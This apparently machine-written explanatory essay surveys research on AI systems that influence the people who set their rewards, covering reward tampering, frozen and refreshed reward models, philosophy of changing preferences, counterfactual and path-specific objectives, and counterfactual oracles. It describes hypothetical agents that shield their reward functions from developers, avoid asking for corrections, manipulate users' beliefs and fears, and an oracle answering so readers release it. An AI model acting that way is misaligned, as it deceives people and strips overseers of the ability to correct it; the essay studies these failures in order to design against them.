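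An agent that plans for changes to its reward function will protect it from accidents, but also from its developers. An agent that ignores such changes lets developers modify the reward function but doesn't protect it from accidents. Which is better depends on which problem worries the developers more. Developers may be making this choice without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses which suggest that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, naturally plan for such changes. Q-learning, which learns from the best action available at the next step even if the agent doesn't take it, may naturally ignore them.

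One drawback of ignoring changes is that the agent has no reason to seek out a correction, even if it could tell that one was coming. Another is that it can't prepare for a goal that is likely to change. An agent that is uncertain about its future goal and plans for several possibilities may be more careful about side effects, since damage that doesn't matter under one goal might matter under another.

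The proof that such an agent has no incentive to influence its reward function assumes that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on later reward functions. It also assumes that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Privacy fails if, for example, other parties can read the agent's goal, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. For an agent that plans for changes, the proof that it would only want to preserve its reward function also assumes that updates carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might tamper with the function to learn from the user's reaction.

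Privacy is a reasonable assumption for a program on a server but a poor one for a person's wants, because people act on what they want. If the reward function is a stored copy of what Charlie wanted, the assumption can hold, but the guarantee covers only the copy and does not stop the assistant from frightening Charlie. If the reward function is whatever Charlie wants now, the assumption is false, because his wants determine how much he drinks.

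Carroll and colleagues consider an initial-scoring agent that makes a new plan at every step and scores it by the person's state at that step. They describe this agent as essentially identical to a current-reward-function agent that ignores later changes. Replanning alters some of their examples. The assistant still pushes the ambitious Derek into poetry, but stops encouraging him once he dislikes it. If his ambition returned, the assistant would start again. The recommender begins with clickbait and switches to news when the user becomes disillusioned. For Bob, replanning makes no difference as long as he stays in the state he started in. The agent leaves him alone if he is in his natural state and feeds him conspiracy theories if he is a conspiracy theorist.

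### Reward models trained once and reward models refreshed

Developers do something similar to initial scoring when they fit a reward model once and train a policy against it without updating it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward modelling can be interpreted this way, with the fitted model representing people's cognitive state when they gave their judgments. While the model stays frozen, the policy can't raise its reward by changing anyone's mind. But if an answer swayed the rater during the original comparison, the model still reflects the swayed judgment.

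The paper describes a hypothetical case in which developers fit a personal reward model to one user of a therapy chatbot and train the chatbot on long simulated conversations. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the model is fitted, the chatbot is likely to encourage them, even if he would have questioned them later. Most reward models combine many people's judgments, so they preserve something closer to a group's standards when the judgments were collected than to any one user's wishes.

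Freezing a reward model also causes a problem unrelated to influence. The model only approximates people's judgments, so a policy trained hard against it will find outputs that it overrates. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. Developers can reduce it by collecting new judgments on the new policy's outputs and refitting the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this process in simulations where a "gold-standard" reward model replaces human judges, so that the researchers know the true score of every output. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the fitted models came closer to the gold standard, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Starting each round's training from the original base policy was the most robust approach, although it left less room for optimisation.

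A gold-standard model does not come to like flattery because the last policy flattered it. The simulations can therefore measure how much accuracy developers gain by refreshing a reward model, but not how much influence they let back in. With human judges, refreshing opens a path between rounds:

```
first policy → people → new judgments → new reward model → second policy
```

The first policy still has no incentive to use this path, as long as developers train it only against the first reward model. In this way it resembles an agent that ignores later changes to its goal. But if it shifts people's tastes as a side effect, their new judgments will reflect the change, and the second policy will earn reward for satisfying the shifted tastes.

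Developers' choices could restore some of the incentive too. Suppose they try several training methods, run each for a few rounds and keep the one whose users give the highest ratings by the end. Some of those users may be happier because the product improved, and others because it made them easier to please. Choosing a method by its users' latest ratings amounts to momentary scoring over a long horizon, even though each training run optimizes only for its own reward model.

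Refreshing the model helps people like Derek. He dislikes being a poet, so a reward model fitted to his new judgments would no longer reward the agent for encouraging him. It does not help Bob if he was already a conspiracy theorist when developers fitted the first model. The agent has kept him one, and Carroll and colleagues point out that a person in his position may express the same preference again. Retraining can therefore correct influence that people come to regret, but it reinforces any that they come to welcome.

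Refreshing the model of a person's preferences can even cause harm that a frozen model would have avoided. Suppose developers fit the first model while Bob is in his natural state, and a friend gets him interested in conspiracy theories just before they refresh it. With the old model, the agent would have left Bob alone, and he would have lost interest by the next step. The new model instead rewards the agent for keeping him interested.

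If the levelling-off after three rounds also occurred with human judges, developers would get most of the gain in accuracy from the first few refreshes, while each later one would be another opportunity for the product to influence the standard they judge it by. Developers could not tell from the new judgments alone whether this had happened. They would also need to know what the same people would have wanted without the product.

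## Should earlier preferences bind people who have since changed their minds?

A frozen reward model scores an agent by what people used to want, while a refreshed one uses what they want now, however they came to want it. Philosophers faced the same choice when they asked how someone should plan a life in which their values will change. In *Prudence* (1980), Bricker held that whether a person lived prudently depends on their own concept of the good, but he immediately faced the problem that this concept keeps changing.

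### The case for the earlier self

A person's earlier preferences have the strongest claim to bind when the person foresaw the change and asked for protection against it. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He also makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit finds it understandable if she feels bound to the young man she made the promise to and believes that the older man cannot release her from it.

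Alice did something similar when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. Pettigrew (2018) gives a harder case in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Fernando's pension scheme lets him commit irrevocably to giving a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He wants to sign up, but he knows that after retiring he will prefer to give the money to his children. That later preference reflects a change in his values rather than a craving, so it is less clear that the younger Fernando may bind the older one.

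The risk of manipulation is another reason to favor a person's earlier preferences. If later approval were enough to justify a change in preferences, an agent could justify any change by persuading the person thoroughly enough. An assistant that persuaded Alice to stop worrying about her health would then be at fault only if it failed to persuade her fully. Her initial preferences may be unwise, but at least the agent did not influence them.

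Neither argument supports holding everyone to everything they once wanted. Initial scoring treats each preference as if its holder had asked to be bound by it, as the nobleman did when he signed his document. Parfit points out that many desires depend on our still having them when the time comes. Someone who wants to swim this evening usually wants to do so only if they still feel like it by then, so insisting on the swim would misread even their earlier wish.

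### The case for the later self

People also change their minds because they learn something, recover from an illness or grow up. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but has lost all interest and now wants to study particle physics. If friends invite her to join a band on the same day that a university offers her a place, it would be strange for her to join the band for the sake of a wish she no longer has. Parfit discusses someone who for years wanted to be a poet, even if he later lost the desire, and then did lose it. Most people would deny that he now has any reason to write poems. But this is awkward for anyone who thinks that prudence gives equal weight to every part of a life, because if future desires count before a person has them, it is hard to explain why past desires count for nothing.

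The later self usually knows more and has to live with the result, but later approval can be a poor guide even without manipulation. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She knows that if she goes ahead, she will love that particular child and won't wish she had waited, but this is hardly a reason to conceive now.

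In other cases, a person will regret whichever option they choose. Cheragh is considering whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would find the book poor and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

### Several answers about one course of therapy

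Suppose that Nadia avoids company and asks a therapy assistant to help her turn down invitations. The assistant could instead coax her into seeing people, and after some months she would enjoy it. These invented numbers show how each version of Nadia would score the life that follows:

| | Nadia now | Nadia after months of company |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant leaves her habits alone | 6 | 3 |
| The assistant coaxes her into company | 2 | 8 |

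Initial scoring would have the assistant leave her alone, by 6 to 2.

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers someone who would prefer being single if married, and being married if single. He argues that a life should be judged only by how the person feels about it while leading it. Nadia gives her solitary life a 6 while living it, and would give her sociable life an 8 while living that, so on this view the sociable life is the better choice.

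Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the values of a person's different selves. If the assistant leaves Nadia alone, her values stay the same and the average is 6. If it coaxes her, and her later self has weight w, the average is 2(1 − w) + 8w, which is higher than 6 only when w is more than two thirds. Pettigrew spends the second half of his book on how to set these weights.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) suggests looking at how Nadia came to prefer solitude. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* when people have unknowingly limited their wants to what seems available, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. One sign is that the preference reverses once the option becomes available. If Nadia dislikes company only because she believes that nobody would have her, her score of 6 deserves less respect. An assistant that made her content with being alone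 would give her the same kind of preference.

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), would doubt that Nadia can fill in the right-hand column. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what people care about and teach them something they couldn't have known beforehand. Nadia can't evaluate a life if she has no way of imagining its value to her, but she can decide whether she wants to discover who she would become. On this view, the assistant should ask her whether she does.

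Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes people who work towards values they only partly grasp, such as a student who takes a music class hoping to love music she doesn't yet enjoy. If Nadia already senses that she is missing something in friendship and is trying to see it better, the assistant can help her and judge its help by the value she is working towards. If she has no such aim, coaxing her does not count as helping her aspire. Parfit's poet matters mainly after the therapy is over. Once Nadia enjoys company, her old wish to avoid it gives her no reason to avoid it again, unless she had asked somebody to hold her to that wish.

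These theories are mostly about how people should choose their own futures. An outside agent that applied Bykvist's standard would favour converting anyone it could make more content, including Bob. Nadia is allowed to gamble on becoming someone else, but it doesn't follow that her assistant is allowed to take that gamble for her.

### What makes a change legitimate?

In *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* (2024), Nora Ammann looks at how a change in values comes about, and in particular at whether people can still examine and steer it. A teacher who gives reasons that a student is free to reject would do well by this standard, but a feed that quietly reorders itself to shift a reader's tastes would not.

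People can also have preferences about how their preferences change. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness and sees no value in frivolity, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. He knows he will if he spends more time with his friend Gail. An assistant that encouraged him to see her would be changing him in a way he already wants. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent such wishes only indirectly, because its reward functions score events, not changes between cognitive states.

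Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make these "meta-preferences" the centre of their proposal. Their agent maximises an estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between the person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied the person may be when they look back at the end.
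- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast the person's preferences may move from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- *Epistemic integrity* requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind those preferences do not grow on average.
- *Empowerment* requires the agent to keep more of the person's options open when it is less sure what they want.

Reflective endorsement alone would repeat the problem of scoring by a person's final state, since an agent could satisfy it by making people easy to please. Bounded influence does not depend on anyone's approval. Its limit on total influence is

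Σₜ d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]) ≤ B

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at step t, π is the agent's policy, π₀ is the baseline, d measures distance and B is the permitted total. In education, the baseline might be a human tutor. Because the formula compares *average* preferences, a policy that was equally likely to push Nadia to either of two opposite extremes could have the same average as the baseline and pass.

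A tight limit would also block large changes for the better. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone whose existing path involves addiction or violence. Their proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it leaves the limits and distance measures open. They also chose the five constraints themselves, whereas Giang's wish to be less serious is his own. Even asking him which changes he wants would not fully settle the matter, because an agent that could make him love frivolity might also be able to make him want to love it. Designers would still have to decide whether to count his earlier or later wishes about change.

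### Acting only where every version agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids judging which changes are legitimate. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward over the whole run, as the person in cognitive state θ would score it, and π_noop is the inaction policy. The agent may influence a person only if every version of that person it could bring about rates the expected result at least as highly as having no system. The inaction policy always passes this test, so *ParetoUD* combines it with a second condition to find a better policy where one exists. The chosen policy must be one that no other passing policy could improve on for one version of the person without making things worse for another.

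ParetoUD rejects coaxing Nadia into company because she now scores it at 2 and inaction at 6. Suppose the assistant could also explain how anxiety works. This would leave her preferences alone, and the two Nadias would score it at 7 and 4. Both prefer it to inaction, so ParetoUD selects it. Without that option, the assistant could only do nothing. The rule also stops an agent from converting Bob, but it stops Diana's trainer from nudging her off the couch too.

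The rule often permits only inaction because every reachable version of the person has a veto. A version is reachable if *some* policy could produce it, even one the agent would never follow. If the assistant could turn Nadia into someone who resents all psychological advice, that version of Nadia would veto the explanation. A more persuasive agent can reach more versions of a person, so it may have fewer permissible actions. This caution is sensible, but it gives a veto even to versions of the person that only manipulation could create.

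Kanwal and Tran expect the rule would often recommend inaction. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is very conservative, and suggest that if nothing else passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. But not building it also has consequences, since Nadia would stay at home. Using inaction as the benchmark favours whatever would have happened anyway.

### Lock-in across a society

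Societies also change their minds, and training AI systems on today's judgments could preserve today's moral mistakes. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, tried to build systems that keep up with moral change. They trained a separate version of the language model Llama 3 on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, and used each version as a stand-in for people of its time. They converted each model's answers to moral questions into scores on 19 dimensions.

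Qiu and colleagues compared realigning an AI to each century's preferences in turn with aligning it to a projection of where preferences were heading. In the most relevant test, they also trained the stand-ins on the AI's outputs, so the AI and the stand-ins influenced each other. The best projection scored 38.96 and the best realignment 38.65, though the two used different training algorithms. Neither approach was consistently better across the tests. The researchers call the results exploratory and acknowledge that their stand-ins had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

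The scoring in this test also treats later values as better, because it rewards values that resemble those of later centuries. It would therefore count a society's drift into cruelty as progress.

Lock-in can also arise without any agent gaining from it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of N − 1 users and one AI who are all estimating an unknown number. The users take noisy measurements, and the AI pools their beliefs and reports the result. They treat its report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence. If λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI, the group settles on a false answer when

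(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The estimates converge on the truth when the product is at or below 1. With 100 users and both levels of trust at 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so any more trust leads the group into error. But a large user base does not guarantee lock-in, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a bigger crowd.

The researchers also simulated 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit debates, who repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised their own views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. The same small language model simulated both the people and the authority, so its tendencies may explain some of the convergence.

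For evidence from real users, they analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models. Over a year, the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages became less diverse among people using GPT-4, but more diverse among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward at all three model updates they could study. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call this evidence preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. People may have started using the tool for different things without changing their opinions.

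*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) describes a counteracting effect. In its model, people with unusual tastes lose more by using an AI as its output becomes more uniform. Once the loss outweighs the effort of doing the work themselves, they stop using it, and their own work makes the next AI's training data more varied. In simulations, diversity recovered substantially within a few rounds. The recovery depends on people noticing that the output no longer suits them. Someone whose tastes had shifted along with the AI's output would notice no loss and have no reason to stop using it.

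## What if outcomes are scored as people the agent never affected would have scored them?

Bob would have lost interest in conspiracy theories by the next step if left alone, but an agent bound to his first-day preferences kept him interested permanently. A designer can avoid this by letting the standard change as Bob would have changed without the agent, and scoring the real outcome by those hypothetical preferences.

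### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues introduce the idea with an envelope. Suppose developers tell a new agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change it. If they tell it to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. But they could also tell it to maximise the reward that *would have been* in the envelope in an hour if they had never switched it on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there. The people with the envelope also get an hour to think, which they don't get under the first instruction.

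The same can work for any reward-learning process. The designer picks a *default policy*, π₀, to stand in for leaving the agent switched off. This policy determines the table η, which gives the probability of each reward function in each possible world:

P(R | η, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

For a world μ, the designer works out which histories h the default policy would produce and which reward functions R the original learning rule ρ would return after each history, then averages the results to get the table entry. The agent's policy does not appear in the formula, so the new process is uninfluenceable even if the original was riggable. The agent's actions can still help it find out which world it is in.

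If the child's parents answer independently and the default is to ask the mother, the right career in each world is the one she would name, so the world where the parents disagree has one correct answer instead of two. This scoring method also stops the chess agent from losing on purpose. If the default is to leave the goals alone and the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its goal is for white to win, whether or not it tried to swap the goals beforehand.

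### A child in a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a four-by-three grid. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father stands one step west and the mother two steps east. Reaching the money scores 10 under the banker function, reaching the stethoscope scores 1 under the doctor function, and every turn subtracts 0.1 under both. An agent that asks neither parent keeps an even mixture of the two functions.

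The researchers trained an ordinary agent, which adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and a counterfactual agent, whose default policy is to walk to the mother. They treated the mother's answer as correct throughout.

| What the agent believes | Ordinary agent's best policy | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then fetch the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
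| Both will say "doctor" | Fetch the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| The answers are independent | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know what the mother would say. The counterfactual agent acts on this and goes straight to the money. The ordinary agent can adopt the banker function only after hearing her answer, so it spends five turns getting that answer even though it already knows what it will be.

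The second case is worse. The ordinary agent knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, and that hearing this would cut its reward. It therefore avoids asking and takes the money under the even mixture, which earns it half of 10 minus the penalty for one turn. The doctor function gives no reward for the money, so by that function the agent has only wasted a turn.

When the parents' answers are independent, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is closer. The parents agree half the time, and the agent then averages 5.2. Otherwise it pursues the wrong career and loses 0.3, so its true average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0.

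These results show that the construction removes three faults: pointless questions, refusal to ask, and asking whoever is convenient. They do not show that the mother is right, because the researchers made her answer correct by choosing the default and then measured both agents against that default.

### Measuring influence against inaction

Carroll and colleagues use a similar comparison to define influence. Their default is the inaction policy, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. People's cognitive states change under this policy too, since people change anyway. A policy π influences a person if it alters the probabilities of the paths their cognitive state might take:

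P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

By this definition, an agent influences Bob if it keeps him a conspiracy theorist when he would otherwise have lost interest, even though his preferences never change. A policy also influences Nadia if it is equally likely to push her to either of two opposite extremes, even if her preferences stay the same on average.

In this sense, an objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. This definition is broader than the one based on arrows. Under initial scoring, for example, every best policy makes Derek a poet and thereby changes what he wants, so the definition covers that change even though it adds nothing to his assistant's score. The definition doesn't distinguish between teaching someone and manipulating them.

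To score by natural change, the designer weights each possible judge by how likely the person was to become that judge without the agent:

U = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

Suppose Bob is a conspiracy theorist when scoring begins. Without the agent, he would return to his natural state at the second step, so the conspiracy theorist scores the first step and the natural Bob scores the rest.

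| | First step | Each later step | Total over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone throughout | −100 | 10 | −10 |
| Expose him throughout | 100 | −100 | −800 |
| Expose him once, then stop | 100 | 10 | 190 |

The best policy gives him one last conspiracy theory and then stops. He loses interest one step later than he would have by himself, whereas the best policy under initial scoring would have kept him interested for all ten steps. If he starts in his natural state, he would have stayed in it without the agent, so the agent leaves him alone.

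To use the formula, the designer has to know how a person's cognitive state would have developed without the system, and how the person would score events in each state along the way. Carroll and colleagues assume both are known in their examples and acknowledge that developers would have to learn them in practice.

### Running two worlds at once

Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to a reward function that people update while the agent runs. Their agent maximises

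Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ)

Here Sₜ is the actual state of the world at step t, and Θ̃ₜ is the reward function people would have installed by then if the agent had followed a fixed policy, π_safe. Designers choose π_safe to have little influence on the updates.

```
agent's policy → actual outcome → reward
safe policy → the reward function people would have installed → reward
```

To evaluate a plan, the agent first predicts the states and updates the plan would lead to. From these and its past experience, it infers what people intend. It then simulates the updates they would have made under the safe policy, and scores the predicted states by the resulting reward functions. The corresponding diagram, a *twin network*, has a second copy of most variables for the world that did not happen. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew a twin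 network for question-answering systems and expected the approach to help with incentive problems in many other settings.

In the world of rocks and diamonds, suppose the safe policy is to walk to the user, who corrects the faulty reward function, and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can predict that following this policy would have led to a function that rewards diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. It gains nothing by avoiding the user or flipping the switches.

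The method depends on the causal assumption that the process that turns people's experiences into updates can be learned and works the same way in the actual world and the simulated one. If this holds, designers don't have to specify in advance how feedback, including feedback the agent has corrupted, relates to what people really want, as they do in assistance games.

An agent of this kind may still have a reason to make real updates more informative, because they can be evidence about the simulated ones. It would usually do this by learning more about the task, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it could also forcefully interrogate the user.

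The guarantee also assumes that the reward function is private, so it protects Charlie no better than a fixed standard did. The unaffected Charlie would still want to drink two units of water a day, and the assistant still scores higher by the unaffected Charlie's standards if it frightens the real Charlie into aiming for three.

### Replacing the person as well as the judge

Farquhar and colleagues deal with Charlie's problem by using the hypothetical person throughout the calculation. They divide the state of the world into a robust part, S, which the agent may use as a means to its ends, and a delicate part, Z, which it may not. Their *path-specific objective* for an action a is

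U(a) = total reward if the agent does a now and follows π afterwards, while Z takes the values it would have had under a default action ā

The notation for this is U_{π, Z_ā, a}. If Charlie's target is delicate, the calculation holds it at two units whatever the assistant does. In the calculation, Charlie therefore drinks one unit even after a frightening message, so the assistant gains nothing by sending it.

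In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), the test for an incentive is whether it would matter if the agent could choose its effect on one variable separately from its action's other effects. Under a path-specific objective, that choice would not matter for anything delicate, because the calculation ignores the agent's effect on it.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. If the person's position is delicate, the agent plans as though the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so it goes the long way.

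If the person falls in for another reason, the agent takes the short way. The researchers also tried an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time and so sometimes pushes the person by accident. It then uses the clear path, and averages 1.43. With a penalty of 11 for each push, it would average 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent. Designers often want an agent to adapt to accidents. But when the delicate thing is a person's opinions, the agent will cater to any change it has caused by mistake.

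Designers can fill in the delicate state in three ways:

| Baseline | What replaces the agent's real effect | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A forecast of Z under a trusted default policy | Designers can simulate the whole system well |
| State | A chosen rule for how Z normally changes | They know how it tends to change by itself |
| Fixed | A recorded value of Z | They can measure it and expect little change |

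A frozen model of someone's preferences is a fixed baseline. The counterfactual reward functions of Everitt and colleagues are a policy baseline plus an assumption of privacy.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the three baselines in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and visited more often if they liked their recommendations. The researchers treated interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence loyalty, since a service may reasonably win customers by being good. All three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests without meaningfully harming accuracy, and each added less than 15% to training time. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others. An older method, which kept moving recommenders between separate groups of users, looked effective at first but ended with more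 drift.

No version stopped the drift completely. Even random recommendations shifted people's interests, and accurate ones shifted them faster because an accurate system keeps showing people the same topics. In this simulation, removing an incentive slowed the drift but did not make the system safe for people.

The objective is also hard to calculate outside a simulation. An article that a user reads today affects both what they click tomorrow and what they believe. To calculate the objective, designers have to work out the clicks as if the user had read the article and the beliefs as if they hadn't. No experiment can put one reader in both conditions, so experiments alone cannot determine the objective's value beyond a single step. Designers need a simulator or further assumptions about how the two effects are related.

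### Which default?

The child in the grid shows how much depends on the default. If the researchers had made the father the default, the ordinary agent that asked him would have been right every time when the parents answered independently. In the case where the mother says "banker" and he says "doctor", the counterfactual agent would have fetched the stethoscope instead of the money. Both versions are uninfluenceable, meaning that the agent cannot change whichever answer the default produces, even if the default policy is itself manipulative.

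A default of doing nothing can leave the agent with nothing to learn from, even though it seems the least manipulative choice. If the child's default is to ask nobody, the learning rule returns the even mixture in every world, and the agent always goes for the money. If the agent among the rocks and diamonds stands still by default, the user never corrects the faulty function, and the agent gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by choosing a safe policy in which the agent walks to the user. The default therefore has to include enough contact with people to reveal their wishes, but not so much that it changes those wishes.

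For a real product, it may be unclear what counts as inaction. Without her assistant, Alice might use a search engine, ask a friend or give up on the diet, and each could leave her with different views about food. A recommender has to recommend something, and Farquhar and colleagues used random article recommendations as the policy baseline in their simulation. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is difficult to define in practice, but still find the concept useful for analysis. They argue that designers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

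The difficulty grows once a system is widespread. Developers could ask what Alice would want if she alone had never had an assistant, but her friends, her doctor and the magazines she reads would still have used one. They could instead ask what she would want if nobody had ever had an assistant, but after some years nobody has recent experience of such a world. The assumption that people form their wishes the same way in both worlds also becomes less plausible as the worlds differ more.

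One reply is to restart the comparison at every decision. The policy baseline of Farquhar and colleagues does this by forecasting from the person's present state, so the hypothetical world stays close to the real one. However, restarting builds all earlier influence into the baseline. If the assistant has already soothed Alice's worries as a side effect, a restarted baseline treats the unworried Alice as if she had never been influenced. A baseline that runs from the first day would still represent the worried Alice, but it requires predicting more and more of a life she did not lead.

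### What unaffected people don't know

If the agent never affected a person, it never helped them either. Suppose that Nadia would have kept avoiding company without her therapy assistant. The unaffected Nadia prefers to be left alone, so she stays at home under natural-change scoring, just as she does under initial scoring. Diana stays on her couch for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues consider this a basic limitation, because an agent designed this way does not try to help people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

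A defender can reply that the hypothetical judge need not be ignorant of the outcome. The formulas apply her standards to what actually happened, so the agent can consider facts she would never have seen. This reply helps if she lacks information, but not if, as Paul would argue, she can't imagine the value of a sociable life without having lived it.

A richer default would help more. If the baseline is an ordinary course of therapy with a person, similar to the human tutor Kanwal and Tran suggest, the standard includes the changes a good therapist would bring about. But designers then have to decide which therapists count as good, and the design was supposed to avoid such judgments about legitimate influence.

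They could also treat Nadia's tastes as delicate and her factual knowledge as robust, so that the assistant earns credit for teaching her things. But the assistant would then have a reason to teach her whichever facts lead to high scores. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to treat as delicate is ethically complicated.

People the agent never affected also have no complaints about it. Everitt and colleagues warn that their agent may ignore a real update if people would not have made it under the safe policy. Suppose Alice finds that her assistant has been buying from a shop she distrusts, and tells it to stop. She would never have given that instruction if the assistant had bought nothing. The reward function might already reflect her distrust, but only if something in the hypothetical world would have led her to express it.

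Their reply is to let developers replace the learning process itself. The agent plans as if the present process will remain, so it has no reason to resist a replacement. If it starts ignoring reasonable corrections, developers can switch to a process that returns whatever reward function people have installed. This restores ordinary correction, but the corrections now come from people the agent may have changed.

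### When the unaffected self approves

Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet without his assistant, so natural-change scoring pushes him into poetry, just as initial scoring did. It also lets the agent keep showing clickbait to disillusioned readers, because they would not be disillusioned if they had never seen it.

Derek came to dislike the life by trying it, and nobody talked him into disliking it. His verdict is the best available evidence about whether the plan was a good one, so a rule shouldn't ignore it just because the agent's influence led to it.

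Carroll and colleagues also consider banning influence outright. The agent maximises its total under momentary scoring, but may use only policies that leave the distribution of paths the person's cognitive states could take exactly as it would be if the agent did nothing. This rules out making Derek a poet and converting Bob, but it also rules out so much else that doing nothing is the only policy it selects in most of the paper's examples.

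### Attempts in less artificial settings

Recommender systems are the most natural place to try these designs because they keep long records of what people chose. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a method that learns how users' preferences change and predicts, before deployment, the shifts a new recommender would cause. Designers define a set of "safe shifts" and penalise departures from them during training. The penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than the unpenalised ones. In the paper, using the method on real user data is still a hope. Nobody can check a model's estimates of preferences directly, so evidence for them would have to come from how well the model predicts behaviour.

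Recent work on reward models for chatbots uses the word "counterfactual" for changes to the answer rather than to the judge. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites a preferred answer to remove features such as formatting, length or tone while keeping its content, and measures how much the reward model's preference changes. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) also aims for scores that do not depend on irrelevant features such as length. Because suitable rewritten examples are hard to obtain, it instead requires the scores to be statistically independent of those features. Both methods could make a reward model less likely to favor an answer for its length, but they would not show how a rater would have judged the answer if earlier chatbots had not shaped the rater's taste.

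*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) comes closer, because it varies the user. Its learned simulator predicts how someone with a given history will respond to an item. In one test, the researchers took users who strongly liked a category, changed some of their five-star ratings to one star, and checked that the simulated response to the same new item changed accordingly. They also ran the simulator through ten rounds of recommendations. A simulator that responds to a person's history could be part of natural-change scoring, which would also need the history the person would have had without the recommender. The paper instead trains a policy on the simulated engagement, and describes the simulator as a useful proxy for reward and "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior".

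## Can reward come only from outputs that nobody acted on?

To score an agent by the standards of people it never affected, developers have to predict what those people would have wanted, and they usually can't check the prediction. For some tasks, they can avoid predicting by hiding a few of the system's outputs at random before anyone reads them. They can then measure what happens when nobody has seen the output, and reward the system only for the hidden outputs.

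### Hiding the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply this idea to *oracles*, AI systems that can only answer questions. An oracle still affects the world through the people who read its answers. As a worst case, the paper assumes that at least one possible answer would lead its readers to release the oracle, and that release would bring it the highest reward available. An oracle that simply maximises reward would give that answer.

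Their *counterfactual oracle* handles each question in five steps:

1. People ask for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces an answer, o.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. An erasure, E, has a small fixed probability.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
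5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F, compares it with o and pays the reward.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o)

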